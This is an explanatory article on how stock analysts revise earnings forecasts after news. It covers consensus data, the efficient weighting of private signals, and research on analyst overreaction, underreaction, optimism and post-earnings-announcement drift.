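# Analysts' Reactions to Earnings News and the Value of Forecasts Far from the Consensus

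## What do analysts forecast, and what would be the right reaction to news?

Stock analysts study listed companies and publish forecasts of their earnings. Researchers mostly use forecasts from sell-side analysts, who work for brokerage firms and write for the firms' clients. An analyst forecasts a company's earnings per share (its profit divided by its number of shares) and revises the forecast as news arrives, especially when the company reports its latest results. Investors compare the reported figure with the average of the analysts' forecasts, and the gap between the two strongly influences the share price in the short term.

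Economists have argued since 1990 about whether analysts change their forecasts too much or too little after news. They have also argued about whether a forecast far from everyone else's comes from better information, overconfidence or a wish to be noticed. Bradshaw (2011), in *Analysts' Forecasts*, already put the number of academic studies of sell-side analysts in the hundreds. To follow either dispute, a reader needs to know what the databases record and what a well-judged forecast would look like.

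### Who the analysts are

The SEC, the US stock-market regulator, distinguishes three kinds of analysts in *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, a guide last updated in 2010. Buy-side analysts advise the mutual funds and other money managers that employ them. Independent analysts often sell their research by subscription. Sell-side analysts work for firms that usually give research away and earn commissions when clients trade. Many of the prominent sell-side firms also run investment banks, which collect fees from the companies the analysts cover, for example for underwriting new shares. Rules that the SEC approved in 2002 forbid firms to tie an analyst's pay to particular banking deals, but these firms still have both investors and companies as customers.

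Brown, Call and colleagues (2013), in *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts*, surveyed 365 sell-side analysts and held 18 follow-up interviews. The analysts named industry knowledge as the most important influence on their pay and the most important input to their earnings forecasts. Accuracy came last of nine influences on pay, as Drake, Moon and Warren note in *Classifying Forecasts*. The other inputs they found most useful were private communication, earnings calls, the company's own guidance about future profits, and accounting reports. Calls, guidance and accounts are public information, available to every analyst. Private information is what only one analyst knows or has worked out. It comes from conversations with managers and an understanding of the industry that other analysts lack.

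### How many forecasts become one consensus

Most of the research draws on I/B/E/S, a database that now belongs to the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG). According to LSEG's *Broker Estimates*, it covers more than 22,000 companies, with forecasts from over 18,000 analysts at more than 950 firms and US data going back to 1976. In its 1998 guide to the analyst-by-analyst file, I/B/E/S allowed for forecasts of up to four quarters and five fiscal years, plus a long-term growth rate, so one analyst could have ten forecasts for one company at once. Researchers can work from that file or from a summary file, which, according to the VU Amsterdam library, holds a monthly snapshot of the consensus. That snapshot can predate news that an analyst has already used. I/B/E/S has also changed the contents of the analyst-by-analyst file between releases, so researchers who download it in different years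 may not start from the same forecasts.

The consensus forecast is the average or median of analysts' current forecasts of a company's earnings. It can include 30 forecasts for a large company and one or two for a small one. According to Stockopedia's *About our estimates data*, the compilers review every estimate older than 100 days and drop those from brokers who no longer cover the company. After a profit warning or a merger, once some analysts have revised their estimates, the compilers remove the old estimates of those who have not. They also leave out forecasts made on a different accounting basis from the majority's, for instance when one analyst treats restructuring costs as a one-off and the others do not.

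Similarly, someone must decide which figure counts as "actual" earnings. For the quarter that Nvidia reported in November 2026, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists earnings of $2.70 a share under US accounting rules and $2.68 on the company's adjusted measure. If the consensus were $2.69, the first figure would beat it and the second would miss. In such cases, I/B/E/S restates the reported number on the basis that most analysts used, as LSEG explains in *IBES Actuals*.

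Researchers often build a consensus of their own. Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, whose model supplies the benchmark below, averaged all forecasts issued at least a day before the one under study, weighting each by one divided by its age in days. Suppose three analysts forecast $1.04, $1.00 and $0.90, and their forecasts are one, ten and thirty days old. The plain average is $0.98, but Chen and Jiang's method gives $1.03 because the day-old forecast gets 88% of the weight. A new forecast of $1.01 is therefore above the plain average but below Chen and Jiang's consensus. Their results held up under equal weighting, but those of other studies might not.

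### One forecast from first issue to earnings report

Take an imaginary company whose third quarter ends in September, and one analyst who follows it.

| Date | Event | Forecast | Revision | Error, once the company reports $2.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | The analyst issues a first forecast | $2.10 | – | +$0.08 |
| 28 July | The company reports a strong second quarter | $2.20 | +$0.10 | −$0.02 |
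| 6 October | The company warns of higher costs | $2.16 | −$0.04 | +$0.02 |

An analyst's forecast revision is their new forecast minus their previous forecast of the same figure. The forecast error is actual earnings minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. Studies of exaggeration, including Chen and Jiang's, instead use the overshoot, which is the forecast minus actual earnings.

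The earnings surprise is reported earnings minus the consensus just before the report, so it measures the error of the analysts as a group. If the consensus on 26 October is $2.12 and the company reports $2.18 the next day, the surprise is +$0.06, even though this analyst's own forecast was only 2 cents off. For example, MarketBeat records that FactSet Research Systems, a financial-data company, reported $4.05 a share for one quarter against a consensus of $4.13, a surprise of −$0.08.

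Researchers prefer forecasts like the one in the July row. Drake and colleagues, for instance, trained their statistical model on forecasts issued within five days of the previous quarter's report, when analysts had about the same public information and were forecasting equally far ahead. The dates in the database are less exact than those in the table. The 1998 guide defines the "estimate date" as the day a forecast entered the database, which may be later than the day the analyst published it. For the years before June 1993, the archive had no record of when analysts withdrew forecasts, so I/B/E/S estimated those dates with an algorithm. Studies of the 1980s therefore depend partly on estimates of which forecasts were still in effect.

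### The efficient weight

How far should an analyst have moved? Chen and Jiang start with two pieces of evidence. The consensus, c, stands for everything that is public. The private signal, y, is what the analyst's own work suggests that earnings will be. Each is the true figure plus a random error, and the two errors are independent. The best forecast is then

hy + (1 − h)c

where h, the efficient weight, is the precision of the signal divided by the sum of the two precisions. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so a source with small errors has high precision.

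The formula comes from minimizing the expected squared error. If the signal's error has variance V and the consensus's error has variance U, a forecast that puts weight w on the signal has an expected squared error of w²V + (1 − w)²U. This is smallest when wV = (1 − w)U, so w = U/(U + V), which is the same ratio of precisions.

Suppose the consensus is $1.00, the analyst's own work gives a signal of $1.20, and the consensus is three times as precise as the signal. The weight on the signal, h, is then 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25, and the efficient forecast is 0.25 × $1.20 + 0.75 × $1.00 = $1.05. The weight depends only on the ratio of the precisions. Typical errors of 5.8 cents for the consensus and 10 cents for the signal are realistic in size and keep that ratio at three to one.

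| Weight on the signal | Forecast | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | 5.8 cents |
| 0.125 | $1.025 | 5.2 cents |
| 0.25 | $1.05 | 5.0 cents |
| 0.5 | $1.10 | 5.8 cents |
| 1 | $1.20 | 10.0 cents |

The analyst who uses a weight of 0.5 overweights the signal, and the one who uses 0.125 underweights it. A moderate error in the weight reduces accuracy only slightly. But doubling the efficient weight cancels the signal's entire benefit, so the forecast of $1.10 is no more accurate, on average, than the consensus.

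The same calculation works for public news. Here c is the analyst's old forecast for next quarter, and y is the forecast that the latest earnings report would suggest if it were the only evidence. If c is $1.00, y is $1.20, and the old forecast was three times as precise as the report, the analyst should raise the forecast by 5 cents. Raising it by 10 cents would be overreaction, and raising it by 2.5 cents would be underreaction. Analysts should revise less after a report full of one-off gains than after a report of steadily rising sales, because one-off gains are a less precise guide to next quarter.

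The formula depends heavily on the assumptions that the analyst's errors are independent of the rest of the market's and that the consensus reflects all public information. If the analyst and the market have heard the same hint from management, the formula counts the hint twice. A real consensus contains old forecasts, so an analyst who has only read this morning's news can appear to have private information. Chen and Jiang repeated their analysis with a consensus predicted from up-to-date public data and got similar results.

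### Why one wrong forecast proves nothing

Researchers see the forecast and the consensus, but not the signal, its precision or the weight the analyst gave it. They have to infer the weight from how forecasts turn out, and a single outcome is weak evidence. With the numbers above, and errors that follow a bell curve, about one in three efficient forecasts misses by more than 5 cents. The analyst who went too far, to $1.10, will still be closer to actual earnings than the efficient forecaster about three times in ten. In the imaginary company's table, both revisions went a little too far, since the error after each has the opposite sign to the revision, but that could easily be chance.

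Misreaction can be detected over repeated forecasts. An efficient forecaster's errors are unrelated to anything the forecaster knew when making the forecast, because any such relation could have been used to improve it. Forecasts of $1.10 made with a weight of 0.5 are on average 5 cents too high, and anyone who knows the analyst's habit can predict that error from the forecast's distance from the consensus. Forecasts of $1.025 made with a weight of 0.125 are on average 2.5 cents too low. Tests for exaggeration check whether distance from the consensus predicts errors, and tests for overreaction check whether forecasts tend to be too high after upward revisions and too low after downward ones.

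The pattern also has to hold over many periods. An unforeseen recession makes thousands of forecasts too high in the same year, and counting each as a separate mistake would badly overstate the evidence.

### Optimism, misreaction and misweighting

A constant bias is the easiest pattern to find in forecasts, but it is also easily mistaken for something else. Forecasts made long before the report tend to be too high. In December 2026 analysts expected the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, to earn $427.70 a share in 2027, and MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026) reported that such year-ahead forecasts have usually overestimated growth. Analysts then tend to cut their forecasts. FactSet found that forecasts for a quarter fell by an average of 3.2% over that quarter's first two months, across 20 years. FactSet's Butters (2026) put the average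 at 1.2% across the latest five years. Forecasts sometimes rise instead, as in July and August 2026, when those for the third quarter rose by 1.2% (Butters, *Analysts Increasing EPS Estimates for S&P 500 Companies For 2nd Straight Quarter*).

By the day of the report, forecasts have usually gone from too high to too low. Over ten years, an average of 77% of S&P 500 companies have beaten the forecasts, according to the FactSet data in EconoTimes' *S&P 500 EPS Beats Outnumber Revenue Beats as Earnings Upside Stays Modest* (2026). If forecasts were unbiased, the share would be nearer half. Richardson et al. (2001) called this a "walk down" from optimism at the start of the year to a number that the company can beat at the end.

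Forecasts can be biased even when analysts read news correctly. An analyst who adds 5 cents to every forecast is always too optimistic, but every revision is the right size because the 5 cents cancels when one forecast is subtracted from the next. An analyst can also misreact to news without being biased. Suppose good news justifies raising the forecast by 10 cents and equally bad news justifies cutting it by 10 cents, but the analyst moves only 6 cents each time. The later errors are +4 cents and −4 cents, which average zero but can be predicted from the revisions.

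Analysts misweight private information when they give their own signal too much or too little weight relative to what everybody knows. An analyst may respond perfectly to the earnings report and still give a private signal twice the weight it deserves, whether the signal is favourable or not. The average error is again zero, but here the forecast's distance from the consensus predicts the error.

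In real data the three are mixed together. Suppose analysts are optimistic about some companies, start the year with forecasts 10 cents too high, and cut them by 5 cents by summer, while their forecasts for other companies start with no bias. Earnings for the first group then come in 5 cents below the summer forecast, and the second group has no cuts and no errors. When the two groups are pooled, errors go in the same direction as revisions, which looks like underreaction even though no analyst misjudged any news.

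Accuracy cannot stand in for a test of weighting either, because, as Chen and Jiang point out, it also depends on the quality of the analyst's information. Suppose a second analyst has a signal as precise as the consensus, so that the efficient weight is 0.5, but uses 0.7. That analyst's typical error is 4.4 cents, compared with 5 cents for the first analyst, who weighted a weaker signal perfectly.

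## Do analysts overreact or underreact to the last earnings report?

The economists Werner De Bondt and Richard Thaler opened this dispute in 1990. They had already found that shares with the worst returns over three to five years tended to do well afterwards, and they suspected that investors had become too pessimistic about those companies' earnings. De Bondt and Thaler (2012), in *Do Analysts Overreact?*, credit the idea to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people's intuitive forecasts give too much weight to recent news and too little to long-run averages. Professional analysts were a demanding test of the idea, because if even they overreacted, ordinary investors probably did too.

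### Forecast changes and actual changes

De Bondt and Thaler took the consensus forecasts that I/B/E/S recorded each April from 1976 to 1984, for the current year and the year after. From each forecast they subtracted the company's latest annual earnings, which gives the forecast change (not to be confused with a forecast revision). They also subtracted the latest annual earnings from what the company went on to report, which gives the actual change. They divided both by the usual variation in the company's earnings, so that volatile companies would not dominate, and then estimated a and b in

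actual change = a + b × forecast change

*Earnings Forecasts and Share Price Reversals* (De Bondt, 1992) reports a slope, b, of 0.648 for one-year forecasts and 0.459 for two-year forecasts. Roughly speaking, if analysts expected one company's earnings to grow by 10 cents more than another's, the actual difference was about 6.5 cents after one year and 4.6 cents after two.

An efficient forecaster would have a slope of one. If last year's earnings were $1.00, the analyst who forecasts $1.10 when the evidence supports $1.05 predicts a change of 10 cents, while the average actual change is 5 cents, so the slope is 0.5. A slope below one means forecasters could have reduced their errors by shrinking every predicted change, so De Bondt and Thaler called it overreaction. The intercept, a, was negative, which is a sign of optimism, but the same amount of optimism in every forecast would have left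 the slope at one.

The evidence came from only nine Aprils, and the companies went through the same recession in the early 1980s. The forecasts were from I/B/E/S but the actual earnings were from Compustat, an accounting database, so if a company took restructuring charges two years running, its forecast could seem far too high only because analysts had left the charges out. De Bondt acknowledged that past earnings and share prices explained only a small part of the variation in forecasts. The test showed that forecast changes were too large, but not what the analysts were overreacting to.

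### Errors that repeat

Other researchers asked the narrower question of whether analysts make full use of the latest earnings report. If they do, that report should not help predict their next error. Mendenhall (1991) found in *Evidence on the Possible Underweighting of Earnings-Related Information* that analysts underestimated how far one quarter's forecast error carries over into the next, a pattern called serial correlation. When a company beat their forecast, they raised the next one by too little, and the company tended to beat that one too.

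Abarbanell and Bernard (1992) examined both quarterly and annual forecasts. Constantinou, Forbes and Skerratt (1999), in *Analyst underreaction to past information about earnings*, set out the annual test, which is the regression

forecast error = α + β × previous year's earnings change

If forecasts were efficient, β would be zero. Abarbanell and Bernard used forecasts for 178 companies from 1976 to 1986 and found a β of 0.08 for those issued before the first-quarter report. This means that if a company's earnings had risen by 50 cents the year before, its earnings would be 4 cents above the forecast on average. By the time the third-quarter report was out, β had fallen to 0.03. Analysts underreacted, then corrected part of the mistake during the year.

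The forecasts came from Value Line, a research publisher that issues a single forecast for each company. This avoids a problem with consensus forecasts, which can repeat an error because some analysts haven't updated. If half the analysts revise correctly after a strong quarter and the other half leave their old forecasts unchanged, the average will be too low again the next quarter.

Francis and Philbrick (1993) offered another explanation for the Value Line result. One group at Value Line writes the forecasts and another decides which shares to recommend. Francis and Philbrick argued that when the second group rates a share a "sell", the forecaster raises the earnings forecast to stay on good terms with the company's managers. They estimated that forecasts were about 12% too high for "sell" shares and 3% too high for "buy" shares. Once they allowed for the recommendation, past earnings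 changes no longer predicted forecast errors. But Constantinou and colleagues still found underreaction in a large British dataset after making the same allowance.

A few disastrous quarters can also distort these regressions. Abarbanell and Lehavy (2003) showed that extremely negative errors are more common than extremely positive ones, and that researchers reach different conclusions depending on how much weight they give the extreme errors. To address this, Berger and Kaplan's draft paper *The Rational Modeling Hypothesis to Explain Analyst Underreaction to Earnings News* (2014) reran its test with a method based on medians and again with only the direction of each surprise, and found that errors still repeated. For every 10 cents of surprise, analysts' forecasts for the next quarter left out about 3.7 cents that would persist. The correlation between errors lasted for at least three quarters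 and had essentially vanished after eight.

### One mistake with two names

The two kinds of study can reach different conclusions even about a single analyst. Suppose an analyst expected two companies to earn $1.00 in each of the next two quarters. Company A then reports $1.10 and Company B reports $0.90. 60% of any surprise persists into the following quarter, but the analyst believes only 20% does.

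| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the first quarter | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Reported for the first quarter | $1.10 | $0.90 |
| New forecast for the second quarter | $1.02 | $0.98 |
| Reported for the second quarter | $1.06 | $0.94 |
| Forecast change from the last report | −8 cents | +8 cents |
| Actual change from the last report | −4 cents | +4 cents |
| First error | +10 cents | −10 cents |
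| Second error | +4 cents | −4 cents |

A researcher who follows De Bondt and Thaler compares the actual changes in earnings with the forecast changes, finds a slope of 0.5 and concludes that the analyst overreacts. One who follows Mendenhall compares the second forecast errors with the first, finds a slope of 0.4 and concludes that the analyst underreacts. Both have measured the same mistake, which is that the analyst revised by only 2 cents after each report when the news justified 6. The forecast stayed too close to the old $1.00, so it implied too large a move back from the latest earnings. This is underreaction by the usual definition, which compares the actual revision with the justified one.

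Real analysts seem to have done something similar. De Bondt sorted companies into five groups by their one-year growth forecasts, set each group's earnings five years before the forecast at 100, and removed the growth common to all companies. In the group with the highest forecasts, earnings had dropped from 86 to 53 in the year before the forecast, and they recovered to 84 the year after. Analysts were predicting a rebound, as for Company B. In the group with the lowest forecasts, earnings had jumped from 106 to 134 and then fell back to 106. So the most extreme forecasts mostly predicted that the latest change in earnings would reverse, whereas people who give recent news too much weight would have predicted that it would continue.

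This supports Abarbanell and Bernard's conclusion that the forecasts from 1990, even if too extreme, were not overreactions to earnings. The example does not fit the cases where analysts predicted falling earnings, though, because earnings fell even more than forecast. De Bondt attributed this to optimism, and it may mean that analysts treat good and bad news differently.

Kenourgios and Pavlidis (2004), in *Individual Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*, ran both regressions on one British investment bank's forecasts for 321 companies from 1989 to 2002. Forecast changes were too large, but the previous year's earnings change did not reliably predict errors in either direction. Analysts may therefore also overreact to news unrelated to the last report, such as a new product or a change of management. The regression of actual changes on forecast changes does not distinguish this from overreaction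 to the last report.

Constantinou and colleagues objected to the other regression. They argued that a positive β indicates underreaction only when earnings continue in the same direction. When earnings reverse, as they do for Company A, a positive β means that analysts exaggerated the reversal. Constantinou and colleagues estimated the two cases separately and, when earnings continued in the same direction, found about six times as much underreaction as Abarbanell and Bernard had. But they sorted companies by what earnings did in the year being forecast, which no analyst could have known. Companies whose earnings kept rising are also more likely to have beaten their forecasts, so the sorting itself could produce a large coefficient. Their argument about how to interpret β is sound, but the size of their estimate is not good evidence that analysts were that slow to react.

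### Do share prices make the same mistake?

Share prices have historically shown a pattern like the one in analysts' forecast errors, even though investors are free to ignore a forecast they think is too low. After a company reported surprisingly good earnings, its shares jumped and then tended to keep rising for weeks or months, while after a bad surprise they tended to keep falling. Researchers call this post-earnings-announcement drift (PEAD). Bernard and Thomas found around 1990 that much of the drift came when the company published its next results (recounted in Kettell, McInnis and Zhao, 2022, *Why Has PEAD Declined Over Time?*). Investors behaved as if they expected each quarter's earnings to match those of the same quarter a year earlier, and were surprised again when good news persisted.

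Abarbanell and Bernard asked whether investors had simply picked up the mistake from analysts. If they had, the predictable part of analysts' next errors would be large enough to explain the later price movement, but it was at most about half that large. For example, if shares typically rose another 2% after a good report, analysts' slowness could explain at most about 1%. The rest must have had another cause, perhaps investors who reacted more slowly than analysts or trading costs that made it unprofitable to correct the price.

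The link between extreme forecasts and longer-term reversals in share prices is also uncertain. De Bondt calculated the profit from buying the fifth of companies with the lowest forecast growth and betting against the fifth with the highest. After 18 months, the profit was about 4% using one-year forecasts and 15% using five-year forecasts, but the five-year data covered only three Aprils and the estimates were imprecise. Abarbanell and Bernard found no clear link between the extreme forecasts and the reversals.

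### Is there still a drift?

The drift may be gone for larger US companies. *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift* (Martineau, 2022) studied more than 312,000 announcements from 1984 to 2019, measuring surprises against analysts' forecasts. Surprises have not predicted returns over the next 60 trading days since 2006 for larger companies, or since about 2016 for the smallest, known as microcaps. Larger companies' share prices now respond about six times as strongly on the day of the announcement as they did in the 1980s. *Warp speed price moves* (2026), which examined all trades and quotes, also found that after-hours prices of the most liquid US shares now adjust extremely fast.

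Kettell and colleagues suggest that the drift has shrunk because earnings news itself has changed, although the usual explanation is faster trading. Companies with unusually good or bad earnings growth in one quarter have become less likely to repeat it in the next, so investors have less to be surprised by, even if they are no better at reading reports. When they accounted for this change, the downward trend in the drift was less than half as steep and no longer statistically significant.

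Other recent papers still find a drift. UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Post-Earnings Announcement Drift a Thing?* describes how Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, a finance professor at UCLA, tried to reconcile the results. He recreated one paper's drift strategy on data from 2001 to 2024 and got a t-statistic of 2.18, just above the value of about 2 that researchers usually require. Without microcaps, which make up about 3% of the market's value, the t-statistic fell to 1.43. That is too weak to establish a drift among larger companies, but it does not rule one out.

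In *Huge If True*, which appeared in November 2026, Graeber, Roth and colleagues estimated the drift from 224,350 announcements by more than 7,500 US companies from 1984 to 2023. They measured each surprise as a percentage of the share price. When the surprise was 0.1 percentage points larger, the shares returned about 0.20 percentage points more over the first five trading days, and another 0.11 points from then until about the sixtieth. The average drift was therefore sizeable, but it covers four decades and gives small companies as much weight as large ones, so it is compatible with Martineau's finding that the drift has disappeared in recent years.

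Graeber and colleagues mainly studied how investors respond to surprises of different sizes. Share prices respond sharply to small surprises and much less, cent for cent, to large ones. An investor who doesn't know how much a cent of extra earnings is worth can reasonably treat a huge surprise as a sign that these earnings are a poor guide to the company's long-term value. They tested this on 896 US adults who had trading accounts. Some had to read extra text and predict the share-price reaction within 40 seconds. This group responded about a quarter less than the others to surprises overall, but about a quarter more to small ones.

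Shares of companies that are hard to value showed the same pattern. If investors had made a mistake, the pattern would have reversed over the following weeks. It did not clearly do so, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a reversal. A weak response to a large surprise shows underreaction only if the later returns or forecast errors are also predictable.

### Do clients want slow forecasts?

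A simple rule would improve analysts' forecasts, but Berger and Kaplan suggest that clients may not want analysts to use it. An analyst sells a spreadsheet model of the company and a written analysis as well as a forecast. Suppose an airline earns 10 cents more than expected and the analyst can't yet tell whether the cause was fuel, wages or ticket prices. The analyst could immediately raise the next forecast by a fixed share of the surprise, but the forecast would then disagree with the model unless the analyst also guessed at changes to the model and corrected them later. Clients would have to follow all these changes, so it might be better to wait until the cause is clear.

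Clients seem to value other qualities more than earnings estimates. In surveys by the magazine *Institutional Investor* from 1998 to 2003, investors ranked industry knowledge first every year, and earnings estimates came between fifth of 10 qualities and twelfth of 15. Ignoring the last surprise also reduces accuracy less than it might seem. Berger and Kaplan found that the surprise explained 15% of the variance in forecast errors at the start of the quarter. Removing all of that variance would reduce the typical error by only about 8%.

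Investors elect the magazine's "all-star" analysts, and their votes influence analysts' pay. If clients disliked repeated errors, the stars should have made fewer of them. But in forecasts issued within three days of an earnings report, the stars' errors were slightly more persistent than other analysts', although the difference could easily be chance. The stars were more accurate overall, so clients seem to reward accuracy without caring about this particular source of error. Berger and Kaplan also infer that investors prefer a slower reaction to earnings reports, but their evidence, a difference of 5.4% with a t-statistic of 1.58, is too weak to support this. Investors may also vote for analysts because of their industry knowledge, without noticing whether their errors persist.

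Some quarters' earnings surprises persist more than others', and analysts' forecasts captured about half of this variation, which would be unlikely if they applied the same crude rule every time. Berger and Kaplan also found that analysts' errors continued to repeat after the drift in share prices had stopped, so analysts were not just copying slow prices. Both results are compatible with deliberate waiting and with analysts who understand persistence but consistently underestimate it.

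Company managers also publish earnings forecasts, but they have no research clients to please. *Do management earnings forecasts fully reflect information in past earnings changes?* found that managers also underreact to past earnings changes, at least partly because they unintentionally misjudge the information. Managers have their own reasons to forecast cautiously, such as wanting to beat the forecast later. Still, if managers underestimate how long a change in earnings will last, client demand is unlikely to be the only reason analysts do too. Analysts partly corrected for the managers' mistake, but they underreacted more when the managers' forecasts were further off.

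## Do analysts react differently to good and bad news?

Most tests of how analysts use earnings reports fitted one slope to good and bad news together, which could hide a difference in how analysts react to each. Suppose analysts cut their forecasts too little after earnings fall and raise them too far after earnings rise, so that the forecasts are too high both times. The errors then slope upwards after bad news and downwards after good news, and a single line through all of them could be nearly flat.

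### A slope for each kind of news

Easterwood and Nutt (1999), in *Inefficiency in Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*, looked for this pattern by modifying Abarbanell and Bernard's regression of forecast errors on the previous year's change in earnings. They ranked companies by that change, left out the middle third as ordinary news, and estimated separate slopes for bad and good news.

Easterwood and Nutt found that analysts underreact to bad news and overreact to good news. For example, if earnings fell by 50 cents at one company and $1.00 at another, and their next earnings came in 10 and 20 cents below the forecast, the slope is +0.2, which is underreaction. If earnings at two other companies rose by 50 cents and $1.00, and their next earnings came in 5 and 10 cents below the forecast, the slope is −0.1, which is overreaction. All four forecasts are too high, which is why Easterwood and Nutt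 called the result systematic optimism in response to information. Unlike a constant bias, this optimism grows with the size of the news.

Amir and Ganzach (1998), in *Overreaction and underreaction in analysts' forecasts*, had found a similar asymmetry by sorting on the direction in which analysts themselves had moved. They used the monthly median of I/B/E/S forecasts of annual earnings from 1976 to 1990. For each month they measured the forecast change (from the last reported earnings) and the revision (from the previous month's consensus). The table gives the slopes from regressing forecast errors on each. Amir and Ganzach subtracted actual earnings from the forecast, so their published slopes have the opposite signs from those in the table.

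| Months before the report | Upward forecast change | Downward forecast change | Upward revision | Downward revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | −0.77 | +0.48 | – | – |
| 10 | −0.50 | +0.44 | −0.77 | +2.75 |
| 6 | −0.28 | +0.42 | −0.29 | +1.60 |
| 1 | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.69 | +0.66 |

A slope of −0.77 means that for every extra 10 cents of growth that analysts forecast, earnings fell 7.7 cents further short of the forecast. In every month, analysts overreacted when they moved up and underreacted when they moved down. Both biases in forecast changes were larger longer before the earnings report, and so was the underreaction in downward revisions. The overreaction in upward revisions showed no such trend.

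Amir and Ganzach attributed the results to three tendencies. People often predict an outcome as extreme as the evidence, which produces overreaction. When they start from an existing number, they tend to adjust it too little, which produces underreaction. Analysts also lean towards favourable forecasts, perhaps to stay on good terms with company managers. An analyst's own previous forecast should be a stronger starting point than last year's earnings, because people feel committed to a judgement once they have announced it. Czaczkes and Ganzach had earlier found in an experiment that people who predicted the level of a simulated share price made less extreme predictions than people who predicted the change, even though both groups saw the same earnings news.

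Some of the slopes are too large for psychology alone to explain. The slope of +2.75 implies that after the consensus fell by 10 cents, earnings came in another 27 cents lower. Analysts who had not yet updated their forecasts probably account for part of this. The researchers measured errors in dollars per share, which gives more influence to companies with few, expensive shares. They found no overreaction in upward revisions among companies with at least 12 analysts. They suspected that errors in measuring the consensus had hidden it, but the overreaction may have existed only among companies with fewer analysts.

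Their counts of forecasts that were too high also don't match their slopes. Ten months before the report, 75% of forecasts were too high after a downward revision, which fits underreaction. After an upward revision, only 47% were too high, and one month before the report only 42% were. If analysts generally overreacted to good news, most of these forecasts should have been too high. The slope can still show overreaction if a minority were far too high.

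### How one error can reverse a result

Abarbanell and Lehavy (2003), in *Biased forecasts or biased earnings?*, argued that much of this literature depends on such a minority. They studied 33,548 consensus forecasts of quarterly earnings from 1985 to 1998 and expressed each error as a percentage of the share price. The average error of −0.126%, about 6 cents on a $50 share, suggests optimism. The median of zero suggests no bias. More errors were positive (48%) than negative (40%), which suggests pessimism.

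Two asymmetries explain the contradiction. Large negative errors outnumber large positive ones, which pulls the average down. Errors below −0.5% of the share price made up 13% of the total, while those above +0.5% made up only 7%. Small positive errors outnumber small negative ones, which makes positive errors more common overall. Among errors of up to 0.1% of the share price, or 5 cents on a $50 share, there were 1.63 positive errors for every negative one.

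A hypothetical example with ten companies illustrates how this affects a test of reactions. All ten had good news last year, and the analysts raised their forecasts by slightly too little.

| Company | Rise in last year's earnings (cents) | Forecast error (cents) | Forecast error with a write-down (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | 8 | −1 | −1 |
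| 5 | 10 | +1 | +1 |
| 6 | 12 | +2 | +2 |
| 7 | 14 | +1 | +1 |
| 8 | 16 | +2 | +2 |
| 9 | 18 | +2 | +2 |
| 10 | 20 | +3 | −37 |
| **Mean** | | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| **Median** | | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| **Slope** | | +0.19 | −0.90 |

In the last column, the tenth company unexpectedly writes down the value of a factory, which takes 40 cents off its earnings. Nothing else changes, but the mean now suggests optimism and the slope suggests strong overreaction to good news, while the median still suggests slight pessimism.

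Abarbanell and Lehavy found a similar split in the real data. They measured news by the last change in earnings, the recent return on the shares, and the last forecast error. For each measure, they estimated an ordinary slope and a rank slope. The rank slope replaces each number with its rank, so an extreme negative error counts only as the lowest one.

| News measured by | Bad news, ordinary slope | Bad news, rank slope | Good news, ordinary slope | Good news, rank slope |
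|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last earnings change | +2.31 | +0.13 | −0.84 | +0.16 |
| Recent share return | +1.60 | +0.21 | +0.09 | +0.20 |
| Last forecast error | +0.23 | +0.27 | +0.05 | +0.17 |

The units differ between rows, so only the signs of the slopes are comparable. All six slopes after bad news show underreaction. After good news, the only evidence of overreaction is the ordinary slope for earnings changes, the kind of test Easterwood and Nutt ran. The other two ordinary slopes could easily be due to chance, and all three rank slopes show underreaction.

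Even the overall slope on earnings changes depends on a small part of the sample. It was +0.82, but it fell to −0.56 without the tenth of the sample that had the worst news and rose to +3.17 without the tenth that had the best news. Removing any other tenth made almost no difference. Easterwood and Nutt left out the middle third, which gave even more weight to the part of the data where the large errors occur. After the very best earnings news, forecasts were too high on average, yet 1.45 companies beat the forecast for every one that missed. Analysts usually expected slightly too little from these companies and occasionally far too much.

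Underreaction to bad news is more robust, but it may not be general either. Abarbanell and Lehavy sorted companies into tenths by their recent share returns. Forecasts that were too high reliably outnumbered those that were too low only in the two tenths with the worst returns. After milder bad news, forecasts were more often too low than too high.

### Do companies' accounts cause the errors?

Abarbanell and Lehavy traced both asymmetries to how companies report their earnings. Profit differs from cash flow because it includes accruals, such as sales that customers have not yet paid for and write-downs of unsold goods. Accounting rules make companies record many losses as soon as they expect them, but gains only later, so a surprise charge can be larger than a surprise gain. A company having a bad quarter may also record every possible charge at once so that later quarters look better. A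 company about to miss the forecast by a cent can sometimes adjust its accruals to report an extra cent or two.

To test this, they estimated how far each company's accruals departed from the level expected from its past record. The most negative forecast errors did come with the most negative unexpected accruals, even when they excluded charges that companies labelled as one-off. But forecasts were also too high when unexpected accruals were extremely positive, and large write-downs do not explain this.

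For the small errors, they subtracted the unexpected accruals from reported earnings and counted again. The ratio of small positive to small negative errors fell from 1.63 to 0.95. This is weak evidence that accruals created the excess of small positive errors, because the subtraction would have moved the ratio close to one whatever the cause. Half of all unexpected accruals were larger than 1.35% of the share price in either direction, while half of all forecast errors were within about 0.15%. After subtracting a number that much larger, the sign of the result mostly depends on the accrual, and accruals were positive and negative almost equally often.

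If analysts could not have foreseen a write-down, the error it causes is not evidence of how they interpret news. But write-downs seem to be more common after extreme news, and an analyst who wanted forecasts to be right on average would account for that.

### Which errors do analysts try to avoid?

Analysts might not want forecasts that are right on average. The usual tests assume that they minimize squared errors, which makes the average of the possible outcomes the best forecast. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of earning $1.00 and a 10% chance of earning $0.60 after a write-down. The average is $0.96, but a forecast of $1.00 has an expected absolute error of 4 cents, compared with 7.2 cents for $0.96. An analyst who minimizes absolute errors therefore forecasts the median outcome, $1.00. That forecast is 4 cents too high on average, even though the analyst has made no mistake. If a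 very bad year doubles the chance of a write-down, the analyst still forecasts $1.00, the average error doubles to 8 cents, and the usual regression finds underreaction to bad news.

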